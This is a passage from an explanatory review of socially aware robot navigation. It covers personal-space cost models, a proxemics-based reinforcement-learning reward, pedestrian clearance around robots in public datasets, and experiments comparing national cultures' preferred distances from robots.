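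Extending a walking person's space farther in front of her makes sense because she will soon be there. A round space seems the safer default for a standing person, since there is little evidence for letting the robot come closer from behind than from the front.

### Forces and predictive control

Some planners use a repulsive force instead of a bell curve. In the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995 to simulate crowds, pedestrians accelerate towards their goals while walls and other people repel them. In its simplest form, the repulsion is A · exp(−d/B), where A sets its strength and B sets how quickly it fades with distance d. With B at 0.3 m, the force at 1 m is about a fifth of the force at 50 cm. Unlike the slope of a bell curve, the force keeps increasing as the robot approaches a person, so there is no flat top for the robot to drive across.

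*HuNavSim* presents a planner that uses the social force model both to predict where people will walk and to score the robot's own trajectories. The score includes "social work", the total of the social forces along a trajectory. As expected, this planner had the best results for social work and for the force on the simulated people. These results are weak evidence in the planner's favor, because it chose its trajectories to keep nearly the same quantity low.

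Model predictive control is a version of the usual plan-and-replan cycle in which the robot adds up the costs at each time step over the next few seconds. A personal-space cost is easy to add to this sum. *SAP-CoPE* (2025) builds its cost by joining a front and a rear Gaussian, as Kirby does, and multiplies the result by an adjustable weight. The resulting personal space extends twice as far in front of the person as behind or to the sides.

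When costs are added up over time, however, a robot that passes a person at 1 m per second accumulates half the discomfort cost of one driving at 0.5 m per second, because it spends half as long beside them. Unless another term penalises speed, the planner will tend to make the robot drive quickly past people, which most of them would probably dislike.

*Safe Gap-based Planning in Dynamic Settings* (2025) includes speed in its social cost, which is the speed at which the robot and person approach each other, plus the robot's own speed divided by the distance between them. A robot driving at 1 m per second straight towards a standing person incurs a cost of 1.5 at a distance of 2 m and 3 at 50 cm. If it stops 20 cm away, the cost is zero. That would be reasonable for a measure of near misses, but the person might still be uncomfortable with a robot parked so close.

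### A reward for backing away

In reinforcement learning, a program practises in simulation and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Engineers often hope that it will also pick up social behaviour, but the 2025 tests of gap-based planners give little support for this. When planners were compared on how long robots spent within 50 cm of a person, several conventional ones, including one with predictive control, did as well as or better than most of the learned ones. In 90% of the trials with the conventional planners, the robot spent less than 3 seconds within that distance.

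A learned planner can still keep its distance if the reward pays for it. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, surround each simulated person with four overlapping bells named after Hall's zones. Their peaks lie at 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 m from the person, with heights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Added together, they give a cost of about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.42 at 45 cm, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.06 at 2 m. The program combines the costs around everyone in view and takes a weighted average over the robot's surroundings, which gives a single intrusion score C. At each step the robot receives

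−λ · (C now − C one step earlier)

with λ set to 15. Moving into people's space costs reward and moving out of it earns reward. The robot also earns 1 for each metre of progress towards its goal and 10 for arriving, and loses 10 for a collision.

Because the formula penalizes increases in C and rewards decreases, the robot recovers what it loses by approaching someone once it moves away. If C rises from 0.01 to 0.05 during the approach, the robot loses 0.6, and it gains 0.6 when C falls back to 0.01. Without discounting, the loss and gain cancel, however close the robot came. But training counts each later step at 99% of the one before, so a gain that comes ten steps after the loss is worth only 0.54. The intrusion then leaves a small net penalty of 0.06, equal to the reward for 6 cm of progress.

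Hall's zones also affect the robot's behavior less than one might expect from the four separate bell curves, because their weighted average is a very broad curve, 3.3 m wide, that blurs the zones together. By a rough calculation for a single person, the robot's score improves more than twice as much when it moves from 2.5 m to 3 m away as when it moves from 50 cm to 1 m away, even though the second move matters far more to the person.

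Even so, the reward changed what the robots learned. Soualhi and colleagues added it to two existing learning methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, and tested them among 15 simulated people, who either crossed a circle or walked along a corridor. The table compares training without a social reward to training with the new one.

| Method and scene | Runs that reached the goal | Average closest distance (m) | Time within 45 cm of someone |
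|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 83% → 87% | 0.48 → 0.65 | 11.1% → 6.6% |
| MultiSoc, circle | 88% → 89% | 0.48 → 0.58 | 12.5% → 9.2% |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% → 74% | 0.16 → 0.67 | 10.9% → 5.5% |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% → 80% | 0.19 → 0.71 | 10.1% → 8.2% |

This may work, even though the penalty for approaching is later offset, partly because this kind of training gives most weight to the next few steps, when the robot has received the penalty but not yet the offsetting reward. A collision also ends the run before any of that reward arrives. Trips did become somewhat longer, for instance 12.56 m instead of 11.78 m for AttnGraph in the circle.

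The distances and times in the table cover only the runs in which the robot reached its goal. Even with the new reward, about one corridor run in five ended in a collision with a person. The researchers call the 45 cm limit the edge of the personal zone, but in Hall's scheme it is the edge of the intimate zone, so the reward did not favour staying out of the rest of personal space. The distances are presumably measured between edges, because an average closest distance of 16 cm between centres would hardly be possible without a collision.

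As in the worked example, the penalty weight λ matters. Raising it made the robots keep further away, but when it was too high they reached their goals less often, because they avoided narrow gaps they could have used. In a dense crowd, such a robot may hardly move. Since the reward acts only during training, changing λ requires another training run, which took about 2.7 hours here, unless the designers build in adjustable settings from the start.

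Soualhi and colleagues also compared the round personal space with one that pointed in the direction each person was walking. AttnGraph spent 6.6% of the time within 45 cm of someone with the round space and 11.7% with the directional one, which was slightly more than with no social reward at all. Robots trained with the directional space intruded about as often in front of people as behind them, so they hadn't learned the intended asymmetry. The researchers suggest that the directional reward is harder to learn from because it changes too abruptly as people turn. If so, the result reflects how well each reward works for training and doesn't show which shape people prefer.

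The simulated people could not help answer that question because they followed a standard collision-avoidance algorithm and had no sense of comfort. Soualhi and colleagues list trials on a real robot and a study of human preferences as future work.

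## How much room pedestrians give real robots

The simplest way to choose a robot's distances would be to copy the ones people keep from each other, but those depend on what the people are doing. In the 42-country survey, people wanted roughly 1 m between themselves and a stranger in conversation. People accept far less when walking past a stranger. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) cites earlier observations that pedestrians typically pass each other at about 75 cm between centres. Subtracting 25 cm for half of each body leaves about 25 cm between their edges, well inside Hall's intimate zone. A robot that copied this would pass people almost as closely as the delivery robot that passed at 20 cm.

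Wojcikiewicz and colleagues used recordings to test whether people in public places treat a robot like another pedestrian. The recordings supported their expectation that people would leave a robot more room than they leave a person, especially when the robot moved fast and the crowd was thin. The researchers also expected people to turn and change speed more sharply for a robot, but the recordings did not support this.

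### Four recordings

The evidence comes from four public datasets of robots moving among pedestrians, although in one the robot mostly stood still. The table's last column gives the approximate number of people who walked near the robot long enough to analyse their movements.

| Dataset | Place | Robot | Usual robot speed | Walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdBot | Pedestrian zones in Lausanne | Qolo, a mobility vehicle with a rider | Wide range, up to 1.3 m/s | 12,000 |
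| SCAND | University of Texas campus, Austin | Spot and Jackal | About 1.5 m/s | 14,000 |
| JRDB | Stanford University campus | JackRabbot | Mostly standing still | 900 |
| SiT | Streets, hallways and crosswalks in Seoul | Husky | About 0.8 m/s | 100 |

The argument relies mostly on CrowdBot because it combines many levels of crowding with many robot speeds. Its robot is unusual because a person rides on it, but in most recordings it drove autonomously or shared control with the rider. The SCAND robots moved faster than the most common walking speed around them, which was about 1.25 m per second. SiT contains only about 15 minutes of robot driving and too few close passes for a solid comparison, so the main results on clearance come from Switzerland and the United States.

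### Encounters and clearances

Because not everyone near a robot is reacting to it, Wojcikiewicz and colleagues counted a pedestrian as meeting the robot only when two conditions held at once. First, the robot had to be roughly in the direction the person was walking, within 35° if it was more than 3 m away, widening to 100° at less than 50 cm. Second, the two had to be on course to come within 80 cm of each other in the next 3 seconds if neither changed speed or direction. Someone walking straight towards a stationary robot at 1.25 m per second would meet the second condition from about 4.5 m away, or from about 9 m if the robot was approaching at 1.5 m per second. The researchers extended each encounter by 2 seconds to include the reaction after passing.

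They then picked out individual pedestrians in the same recordings and applied the same rule to each, as if that person were the robot. This let them compare encounters between people with encounters with robots in the same places.

To measure clearance, the researchers looked at each pair's closest approach, using only the moments when the gap was within 20 cm of its minimum. They compared the gaps around the robot with the gaps that pedestrians meeting the robot kept from other pedestrians. The closeness of people walking in groups would have dominated the results, so the researchers dropped any pair who stayed together for more than a second while the distance between them changed by less than 2 m. This also removed some strangers who happened to follow one another.

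The researchers measured all these gaps from edge to edge. Measuring between centres would have given an 80 cm wide vehicle 15 cm of apparent extra room that was only bodywork, which is more than most of the differences they found.

The measure of crowding was the number of people per square metre within 2 m of each pedestrian, taken as both the highest and the average value along the person's path. A clustering algorithm sorted the paths in CrowdBot into three groups, with typical peaks of 0.19, 0.49 and 0.78 people per square metre. If the 2 m is a radius, these are about two, six and ten people in the circle. The robot's path was split into 4-second pieces and sorted into the same three groups. Density never went much above 0.9 people per square metre, so even the "high" group is comparable to a busy street, where people can still see a conflict coming and make room.

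### The extra room

People left the moving robots more room than they left each other. The table gives the largest extra clearance at each density, and the ratio of approaches within 30 cm of a nearby pedestrian to approaches within 30 cm of the robot.

| Dataset and crowding | Largest extra clearance (m) | Close passes to a pedestrian for each one to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SCAND, low | 0.23 | 10.07 |
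| SCAND, medium | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| SCAND, high | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| CrowdBot, low | 0.10 | 2.29 |
| CrowdBot, medium | 0.06 | 1.42 |
| CrowdBot, high | 0.08 | 1.33 |

Wojcikiewicz and colleagues drew one smoothed curve of the gaps around the robot and another of the gaps around nearby pedestrians. The 23 cm is the widest separation between the two curves among the close passes, not the average. An engineer who added 23 cm to the usual passing distance would therefore overstate the average extra room people gave the robot in close passes.

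Around JackRabbot, which mostly stood still, the extra clearance was weak and inconsistent, and the ratio of close passes stayed below 1.3 at every density. The researchers conclude that the effect is strongest in SCAND, weaker in CrowdBot and weakest in JRDB, in line with the robots' speeds. This order holds at low and medium density, but at high density both measures are slightly larger in CrowdBot than in SCAND, even though the SCAND robots were faster.

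The drop from 23 cm to 5 cm in SCAND fits the idea that people in a crowd have nowhere else to go. In CrowdBot, the extra clearance doesn't shrink steadily as crowds get denser, but it disappears sooner. People still gave the robot extra room at gaps of up to about 35 cm in thinner crowds, but only up to about 20 cm in the densest. The 5 cm in SCAND is the extra room people managed to leave. They may have wanted as much as people in the open did, so the figure is a poor guide for choosing a robot's distances. A planner trained on recordings of dense crowds would learn this reduced distance as the one people prefer.

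The smallest figures are also the least certain. The researchers treated every pedestrian as a circle with a radius of 25 cm, which can make gaps look smaller than they are because most people are much thinner from chest to back than across the shoulders. This error can occur on both sides of a gap between two pedestrians but on only one side of a gap between a pedestrian and a robot, so it may explain some of the extra room the robot seemed to get. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation matters most in the closest passes and leave measuring its effect to future work. An error of a few centimetres would hardly affect the 23 cm figure but could account for much of the 5 cm one.

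Pedestrians who made room for a robot still kept about the same distance from other pedestrians as when they were not meeting one.

### Faster robots get more room

Only CrowdBot's robot speeds varied enough to test the effect of speed within one dataset. For each additional metre per second of robot speed, the smallest gap grew by about 39 cm at low density, 42 cm at medium density and 20 cm at high density. The analysis excluded robot speeds below 0.4 m per second, so at low density the gap grew by roughly 35 cm between that speed and the robot's top speed of 1.3 m per second. A pedestrian's own speed had a much smaller effect, adding 11 cm per metre per second at low density, 3 cm at medium density and 6 cm at high density. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues take this to mean that people find a fast robot more threatening, rather than simply giving more room to anything fast.

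The comparison with walkers is a good check, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the gap affects the robot's speed rather than the reverse. A robot that drives itself, or helps its rider steer, will often slow down when somebody is close, so large gaps would go with high speeds even if pedestrians ignored speed. Comparing only moments with similar crowding removes part of this problem, but a robot in a crowded street can still have an open stretch in front of it. The researchers accept that their recordings can't isolate the effect of speed.

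Experimenters don't have this problem, because they set the robot's speed. The prediction about speed drew on a laboratory study, *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), which had linked speed to comfort. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it fairly likely that people do want more room from a faster robot. If so, a planner that adds up discomfort over time rewards the wrong behavior, since the robot can lower the total by hurrying past people. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues suggest that robots slow down in uncrowded places, where people might then feel less need to keep extra distance.

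### People hardly changed how they walked

Pedestrians who give robots more room might swerve or brake to do so. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues compared encounters with robots and encounters with people, measuring how quickly pedestrians turned, how much they sped up or slowed down, and how abruptly they did so. In CrowdBot, the two kinds of encounter differed by less than 2° per second in turning rate and by less than 0.04 km per hour per second in changes of speed. Some of the differences were statistically significant, but with 12,000 people even a trivial difference can be.

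Because averages could hide a minority who were startled, the researchers compared each person's walk during an encounter with the rest of that person's walk. They again found little difference between encounters with robots and encounters with people. Sudden reactions, meaning turns of more than 45° or speed changes of more than 2 km per hour within one second, were also much the same in both. The other three datasets showed no clear difference either.

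The researchers' explanation is that people see the robot early and adjust their path slightly. This is plausible because a 2° change in direction, too slight to look like a swerve, moves a person 23 cm to the side over 6.6 m, which takes about five seconds at an ordinary walking pace.

But their method could easily miss such an early adjustment. An encounter begins only when the person and the robot are within 3 seconds of coming close, so someone who has already moved aside by then may never count as having met the robot. The researchers tried seven versions of this rule, some more sensitive to early reactions than others, and the main patterns stayed the same, so the result is less likely to depend on the cut-off.

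Another explanation is that the robot made the room. The gap is the same whether the pedestrian or the robot moved aside, and if the robot did, the pedestrian's walk wouldn't change. This is a real possibility in SCAND, a collection of demonstrations of socially compliant navigation, because the people steering the robots were presumably trying to be considerate. The 23 cm could then partly reflect the drivers' idea of good manners, and a designer who took it as the pedestrians' preference would be copying how those robots were driven. The figure is still useful as a description of how people and robots passed each other.

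### Familiarity, gaze and appearance

Laboratory experiments are less realistic than studies on a real street, but they can hold the robot constant. Michael Walters and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire ran some of the first. According to Wojcikiewicz and colleagues, many adults in these trials stopped within Hall's personal zone when they first met a mechanical-looking robot, while children stopped farther away, in the social zone. Distances varied a great deal between individuals. In a later trial, people stayed slightly farther from a robot with a synthesized voice than from one with a natural voice, and came closer if they had met the robot before.

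The laboratory studies agree most about the influence of familiarity. In *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009) tested 30 people and found that those with experience of robots or of pets kept less distance. Syrdal and colleagues recorded smaller distances in the fifth week but not in the second, and their participants met the robots twice a week in between. Getting used to a robot evidently takes more than one repeat visit. Many of the pedestrians in the 2026 study had probably never met such a robot before, so some of the extra room they left may disappear as robots become ordinary.

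Gaze has less predictable effects. When the robot in Takayama and Pantofaru's experiment pointed its head at participants' faces instead of their legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. Mumm and Mutlu (2011), in *Human-robot proxemics*, varied the robot's gaze and how likeable it was. People who disliked the robot moved farther away when it looked at them more, but its gaze didn't affect the distance kept by people who liked it. People may be using distance to make up for unwanted attention. If so, a robot needs some idea of how a person feels about it to choose the right distance.

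In *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) statistically combined the results of 27 studies in a meta-analysis. They found that the person's gender, the robot's broad type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approached had small or inconsistent effects on the distance people kept. Many of the experiments had been reported incompletely, so they had to get some of the data by email or estimate it from the figures and text of the original articles.

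Gender and appearance may matter even when averages show little difference, because opposite effects can cancel out. If women keep farther from a robot that looks at them and men come closer, an analysis that ignores gaze may find no difference between the sexes. Syrdal and colleagues report something similar for the direction of approach. They found no overall difference between men and women, but men let the robot come closer from the side than from the front, whereas direction made no difference for women.

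These combined effects may also be due to chance. With about 30 participants and many combinations of gender, personality, gaze and direction to test, some will look important by accident. Engineers have little reason to program these effects into robots until larger experiments repeat them. For example, a robot that kept farther from women whenever it looked at them would be relying on one small experiment and could well offend them.

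The evidence on appearance is just as hard to turn into a rule. The Hertfordshire participants were more tolerant of mechanical-looking robots, which might suggest that robots should not have human faces. In *Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction*, Wögerbauer, von Castell and colleagues (2024) also found that people wanted more distance from a drone with human-like features. On the street, however, people may have been responding to the robots' hardware. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues point out that JackRabbot is rounded and approachable while the SCAND robots have sharp edges and exposed parts, so appearance could explain some of what they attribute to speed.

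The drone experiments also suggest that human distances do not carry over to all machines. In the first experiment, 28 people wore a headset that showed a humming sphere, 25 cm across, floating in the real room. They moved it to a comfortable distance for talking to it, which averaged 1.84 m from the centre of the head to the centre of the sphere. This is nearly twice the usual distance between two people, about 1 m. Individual preferences varied, with a standard deviation of about 80 cm. For a small humanoid robot, the same researchers cite studies with preferred distances of about 50 cm to 1 m, which is the same as the human distance or less.

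Hantula, Ouellette and colleagues (2023) report in a conference poster, *Proxemic Zones Differ between Humans and Mobile Robots*, that people watching first-person videos were more comfortable when a human approached than when a robot did. This is consistent with the extra room pedestrians give robots on the street, although nothing physically approached the viewers.

The evidence supports using human passing distances as a starting point for a slow robot and adding room as it speeds up, rather than adding the same extra distance for all robots.

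### Different places, different robots

In the 2026 results, the largest extra clearance in thin crowds was 23 cm in Austin and 10 cm in Lausanne. This may not reflect a difference between countries, because the robots in Austin were also faster, carried no rider, looked more industrial, and drove around a campus instead of crowded pedestrian zones. Any of these could produce a difference of 13 cm. The contrast between the two American campuses, which nationality can't explain, is larger than the one between Austin and Lausanne, since people at Stanford treated the mostly stationary JackRabbot nearly like another pedestrian.

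Wojcikiewicz and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of culture. They call for experiments at several sites that vary the robot, its speed and the setting separately. To isolate culture's effect, researchers would need to run the same robot at the same speeds through similar places in each country.

Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, reviewed 39 experimental studies of distance between people and robots published from 2020 to 2025. Thirty took place in laboratories and only two outdoors. More than half tested a single variable, such as the person's posture, and none treated culture as a variable.

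## Experiments on national culture and distance from robots

Most experiments comparing national groups are older than those Nahum and colleagues reviewed. Three of them cover quite different situations: a person choosing where to stand near robots, a robot driving up to a group, and a person steering a robot towards somebody else.

### Two small robots and a participant

In *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013) gave 12 Arab and 12 German participants two tasks with a pair of Nao robots, which are 56 cm tall humanoids. Each group had six men and six women. The robots were switched on but didn't move or speak, and one already stood in the room. In one task, participants imagined the robots having a friendly conversation and placed the second robot where it seemed comfortable. In the other, they were to join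 the conversation themselves, so they placed the second robot and then chose where to stand.

The researchers expected the Germans to leave more room in both tasks. They based this expectation on Hall's contact cultures and on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored whole countries on traits such as individualism. They also cited typical conversation distances of about 51 cm between European Americans and 23 to 25 cm between Arabs, but doubted that these distances would apply directly to such small robots.

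The table gives the average distances, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is calculated from these figures and the group sizes. The article doesn't specify whether the distances are between centres or edges.

| Distance | Arab (cm) | German (cm) | German minus Arab, with 95% interval (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the robots, on their own | 39.8 (8.3) | 42.3 (8.2) | 2.6 (−4 to 10) |
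| Between the robots, with the participant | 60.2 (18.6) | 59.1 (17.7) | −1.1 (−16 to 14) |
| From participant to robots | 65.8 (19.7) | 85.6 (26.3) | 19.8 (0 to 40) |

The Arab participants formed a roughly equilateral triangle with the robots, while the Germans stood further back from the pair. Both groups moved the robots about 20 cm further apart when they joined the conversation themselves.

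The 20 cm difference between the groups is very uncertain. Its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would shift it, is √((19.7² + 26.3²)/12), or 9.5 cm. With groups this small, a 95% interval extends about 2.07 standard errors either way, from just above 0 to about 40 cm. The data fit a difference of 2 cm, too small to notice, about as well as one of 38 cm.

A simple comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about .048, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two populations had the same average. Eresha and colleagues report a p-value below .01 for their planned contrast, a comparison chosen in advance. They may have estimated chance variation from all three distances together, since averaging the six variances in the table gives a standard error of 7.2 cm and a p-value of about .008. But the distances between the robots on their own varied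 far less than the participants' own positions did, so .048 is the safer figure because pooling the distances understates how much the participants varied.

The true difference may well be smaller than 20 cm. With this much variation and 12 people per group, the simple comparison would have reached the usual significance threshold only if the observed difference was at least 19.7 cm. Significant differences found in experiments this small therefore tend to be overestimates. To measure the difference to within 5 cm either way, the researchers would have needed about 166 people in each group.

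Even if both averages are exactly right, they are poor predictors of how far any one person will stand from a robot. If the distances follow bell curves, the difference between a randomly chosen German and a randomly chosen Arab averages 19.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 32.9 cm, and the Arab would stand further from the robots in about 27% of such pairs. Group membership would account for about 15% of the variation, close to the rough estimate of 18% from the 42-country survey, though the agreement may be a coincidence. A robot that used 66 cm and 86 cm as starting guesses would often misjudge an individual's distance.

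Eresha and colleagues suggest that the two groups placed the robots equally far apart because neither saw them as members of its own culture. Alternatively, people may shrink their distance norms to fit small bodies. A Nao is about a third as tall as the participants were, so shrinking the 26 cm difference between European Americans and Arabs in proportion would leave about 9 cm. A difference of that size can't be ruled out, because it falls within the interval for the robots on their own, −4 to 10 cm.

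The result for where participants themselves stood agrees with Hall about Arabs but not with the 42-country survey, in which Saudis wanted more room than Germans. The two results could both be right, because the 12 participants from Arab countries, which the article doesn't name, may have had little in common with the Saudis in the survey. A knee-high robot also has no obvious sex, so rules about distance between men and women may not have affected where the participants stood.

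The robot's size also limits the use of these figures. According to *SensHRPS* (2025), an experiment that used eye-tracking to detect discomfort around robots, people often want more distance from taller or more human-like robots. An engineer who applied the 66 cm from the Nao experiment to an adult-sized humanoid would probably bring the robot too close to people of any nationality.

### The follow-up with moving robots

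Eresha and colleagues ran a second study in which the robots did the approaching. The participants were again 12 Arabs and 12 Germans, mostly the same people. The two robots began about 1.5 m away, talking to each other 40 cm apart. After a fixed time they turned to the participant and walked over, moving 60 cm apart on the way. They stopped 65 cm from the participant in the "Arab" setting and 85 cm away in the "German" setting. They said hello and then spoke gibberish, so that nobody would judge them on what they said. Every participant saw both settings and said which they preferred.

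In each group, half preferred the Arab setting and half the German one. About half of all participants hadn't noticed that the distance differed. Some were uncomfortable for reasons other than distance. The speech was unintelligible, and the robots sometimes looked away because their face detection failed. Two Germans thought the robots were planning to attack them.

The researchers then looked only at people who had noticed the difference and weren't distracted by anything else. Five of the six Arabs preferred the Arab setting. Of the seven Germans, four preferred the German setting, two preferred the Arab one, and one had no preference. So nine of the 12 people with a preference chose the setting for their own culture. If they had all chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time. The researchers accept that this doesn't confirm their expectation, but they see a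 tendency in the expected direction.

Even the tendency looks doubtful once the other participants are included. Six of the 12 Arabs preferred the German setting, but only one of them was in the subgroup, so five of the six Arabs outside it preferred that setting. Those six had either missed the difference in distance or been distracted by something else, yet they split just as strongly in the opposite direction. The subgroup's five-to-one split is therefore poor evidence that distance determined its members' preferences.

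Participants also filled in a questionnaire about negative attitudes towards robots before the robots approached. Arabs and Germans had almost the same average scores, 3.19 and 3.25. People who preferred the closer setting averaged 2.75 and people who preferred the farther one 3.68, regardless of culture. The researchers conclude that personal factors affect distance very strongly. This is plausible, but it relies on the same stated preferences, and about half the participants hadn't noticed the distance they were supposedly choosing. Anxious people may have preferred one setting for some other reason, such as a robot that happened to look away less.

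The researchers planned to repeat the comparison by measuring stop distance, both with people approaching robots and with robots approaching people. That would have removed the second study's main weakness, because participants who have to stop the robot themselves can't overlook the distance.

Later researchers still rely on the 2013 experiment. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction*, a review of robots that speak and touch, cites it as a sign that a single distance may not suit all cultures. *PopNavShift* (2026), which tests navigation software on changing populations of pedestrians, cites it as evidence of cultural differences around humanoid robots, alongside a comparison of how Americans and Israelis avoid collisions. The review's claim is suitably cautious, but because both works cite the same 24 people, they add no independent evidence of a cultural difference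 in distance.

### A robot approaching a group

Joosse, Poppe and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group*, surveyed 181 people online in China, the United States and Argentina. The average of about 60 per country was five times the size of each group in the Nao experiment. Participants judged how appropriate it was for a robot to approach a group of people at various distances. No robot approached the participants themselves, so their answers describe what they considered proper, which may differ from what they would tolerate in person.

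Participants generally wanted the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone, much as they would expect a human to. The Chinese participants accepted closer approaches than the Americans did. The Argentinians' ratings of what was appropriate were more like the Americans'.

Chinese participants accepted the closest approaches, which neither Hall's division nor the 42-country survey would have predicted. Argentina is the only one of the three countries that Hall classed as a contact culture, so Argentinians should have let the robot come closest. In the survey, Argentinians also wanted the least room from strangers, 77 cm compared with 95 cm for Americans and 115 cm for Chinese participants. An engineer who set the robot's distance from those averages would have made it stay furthest away in China.

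One possible explanation is that Chinese participants were more comfortable with robots, and that this mattered more than norms about distance between people. Another is that one survey measured how far away people keep strangers, while the other measured how people judge a robot's approach to others. The participants may also have differed in age or education.

Ratings are also difficult to compare across countries because people can use the same scale differently. Suppose that participants rate a robot's approach one point higher for every 20 cm of extra distance, and that people in one country rate everything half a point higher. They will appear to accept a robot 10 cm closer, even though their preferences are the same. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing the distance each group rates highest, which stays the same when every rating rises by half a point.

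Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017), in *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, conclude from several studies that people tend to prefer robots that follow their own culture's norms, including in non-verbal behaviour. The Argentinian ratings are hard to reconcile with that, unless the norm for a robot approaching a group differs from the norm for conversation between two people. It may well differ, in which case an engineer can't look up the robot's distance in a table of human distances.

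Ten years later, *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, left out the study's national differences and reduced its results to a single recommended distance of about 0.8 to 1.0 m from the centre of the group. Readers could easily mistake this for the distance from the nearest person. If three people stand evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 50 cm, and the robot stops at a gap between two of them, 80 cm from the centre of the circle, it is 70 cm from the centres of the two nearest people. For a robot with a radius of 25 cm and people 50 cm wide, that leaves about 20 cm between edges. If the robot instead approached from directly behind one person, stopping 80 cm from the group's centre would put its own centre only 30 cm from that person's, and the two would collide. A rule that measures from the group's centre therefore also needs to specify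 the direction of approach and the group size.

### The person at the controls

A telepresence robot carries a screen and camera, and a remote operator drives it to talk to people. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* (Shen, Tennent and colleagues, 2018) tested whether operators bring their own culture's distances with them. The online study recruited 774 people in the United States and India to steer a simulated robot. Operators in the two countries kept different distances from the person they approached, in line with research on distance between people.

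This is by far the largest of the three experiments, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be trivial. If the 774 participants were split evenly between the countries and varied as much as the Croatians in *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?*, even a difference of 4 cm would be statistically significant by the usual threshold. But if one operator were picked at random from each country, the one from the country with the larger average distance would keep the greater distance only about 54% of the time. A designer therefore can't decide from significance alone whether a robot should adjust its distance for nationality.

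Whether the results agree with human research also depends on which human research they are compared with. Hall's division puts both the United States and India in the non-contact group, so it gives no reason to expect their people to differ. *My Telepresence, My Culture?* also describes emerging evidence that people's cultural preferences are similar for approaching robots and approaching humans. The Arab-German experiment fits this evidence only loosely, and the Argentinian and Chinese ratings suggest the opposite.

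The operators also had to judge distance from a simulated camera view on a screen, without the warmth or smell that Hall thought people used to regulate closeness. Differences between the countries in screen size or gaming experience could have affected how well people judged it. Indians who took part in online research in 2018 were probably more urban and more used to computers than most other Indians.

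If operators carry their own norms into a robot, their preferences may conflict with those of the people they talk to. An operator who likes to talk at 70 cm can drive up to a colleague who prefers 1 m, and the colleague will probably step back. The operator may not realise why, or may follow. Shen and colleagues discuss what their findings mean for automating such a robot's movements. Software that copied the operator's usual distance would represent the operator faithfully but impose that distance on everyone the robot met. Using the listener's preference instead would change the operator's body language without the operator's consent. The experiment doesn't show which preference should take priority, because it measured only the operators' choices.

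### Newer comparisons

Several newer studies compare countries, though many measure acceptance or comfort instead of distance. *Investigating the Influence of Cultural Backgrounds on Proxemics to Telepresence Robots* (Prilla and Njoya Mouliom, 2025) returns to telepresence. *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation*, the comparison of Spain, Italy and Japan, used six figures: a robot, a boy, a girl, a man, a woman and an elderly woman. Each figure walked towards the participant on a screen at one of two speeds, and the participant pressed the space bar when it seemed too close.

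The advantage of this design is that each participant responds to both people and a robot. If Japanese participants stopped every figure earlier than Spaniards did, the reason could be a general preference for distance or faster reactions. If they stopped only the robot earlier, the difference would have something to do with robots. None of the three older experiments compared the same person's responses to a robot and a human.

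The distances, however, were measured only on a screen. The figures moved at 2.4 or 4.8 cm per second over a path of 10.36 virtual units. If one unit is a centimetre, the fast figure covered the path in just over two seconds. A participant who took a quarter of a second to press the key would let it come 1.2 cm closer than intended, about 12% of the path, so slower reactions would look like greater tolerance of closeness. Engineers can use such results to compare groups or figures, but they can't convert them into a clearance for a real robot.

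Virtual reality gives people a better sense of real distance. For *Virtual proxemics "in the wild"* (2026), researchers took portable headsets to public fairs and recruited Japanese and Italian adults. Fair visitors are probably more varied than university students, although they are still self-selected. The participants met virtual people rather than robots, so the study is useful here mainly for its method. A headset could show the same robot at the same size and speed in both countries, which would remove the differences in machines and surroundings that spoil comparisons between street recordings.

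A survey about a public cleaning robot in Germany and Japan shows how researchers can make national samples more alike. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026) concerns people who come across a robot without using it. From 427 valid responses, the researchers excluded 41 from each country because the respondents failed an attention check. The remaining 176 Germans and 169 Japanese had nearly the same mix of men and women and similar numbers in each age group, from 18 to over 75, so age is unlikely to explain any national difference. But the survey measured whether people accept the robot's presence, and someone who is happy for a robot to clean the station could still want it to stay 2 m away.

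In *Cultural Influences on Human-Robot Interaction*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, Western, Middle Eastern and Chinese participants worked with physical robots. The Western and Chinese participants responded more positively to TALOS, a humanoid, than the Middle Eastern participants, who were more cautious and less comfortable. If discomfort makes people stand further back, this result conflicts with the Nao experiment, in which Arabs stood closer than Germans. The conflict is tentative because "Middle Eastern" and "Arab" are different categories and TALOS is far bigger than a Nao. Still, the result makes it harder to assume that people from a contact culture will welcome a robot at close range.

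None of these newer studies, nor any that Nahum and colleagues reviewed, is similar enough to the Nao experiment or the survey about approaching a group to count as a replication, so the original results have not been retested.

### What nationality stands for

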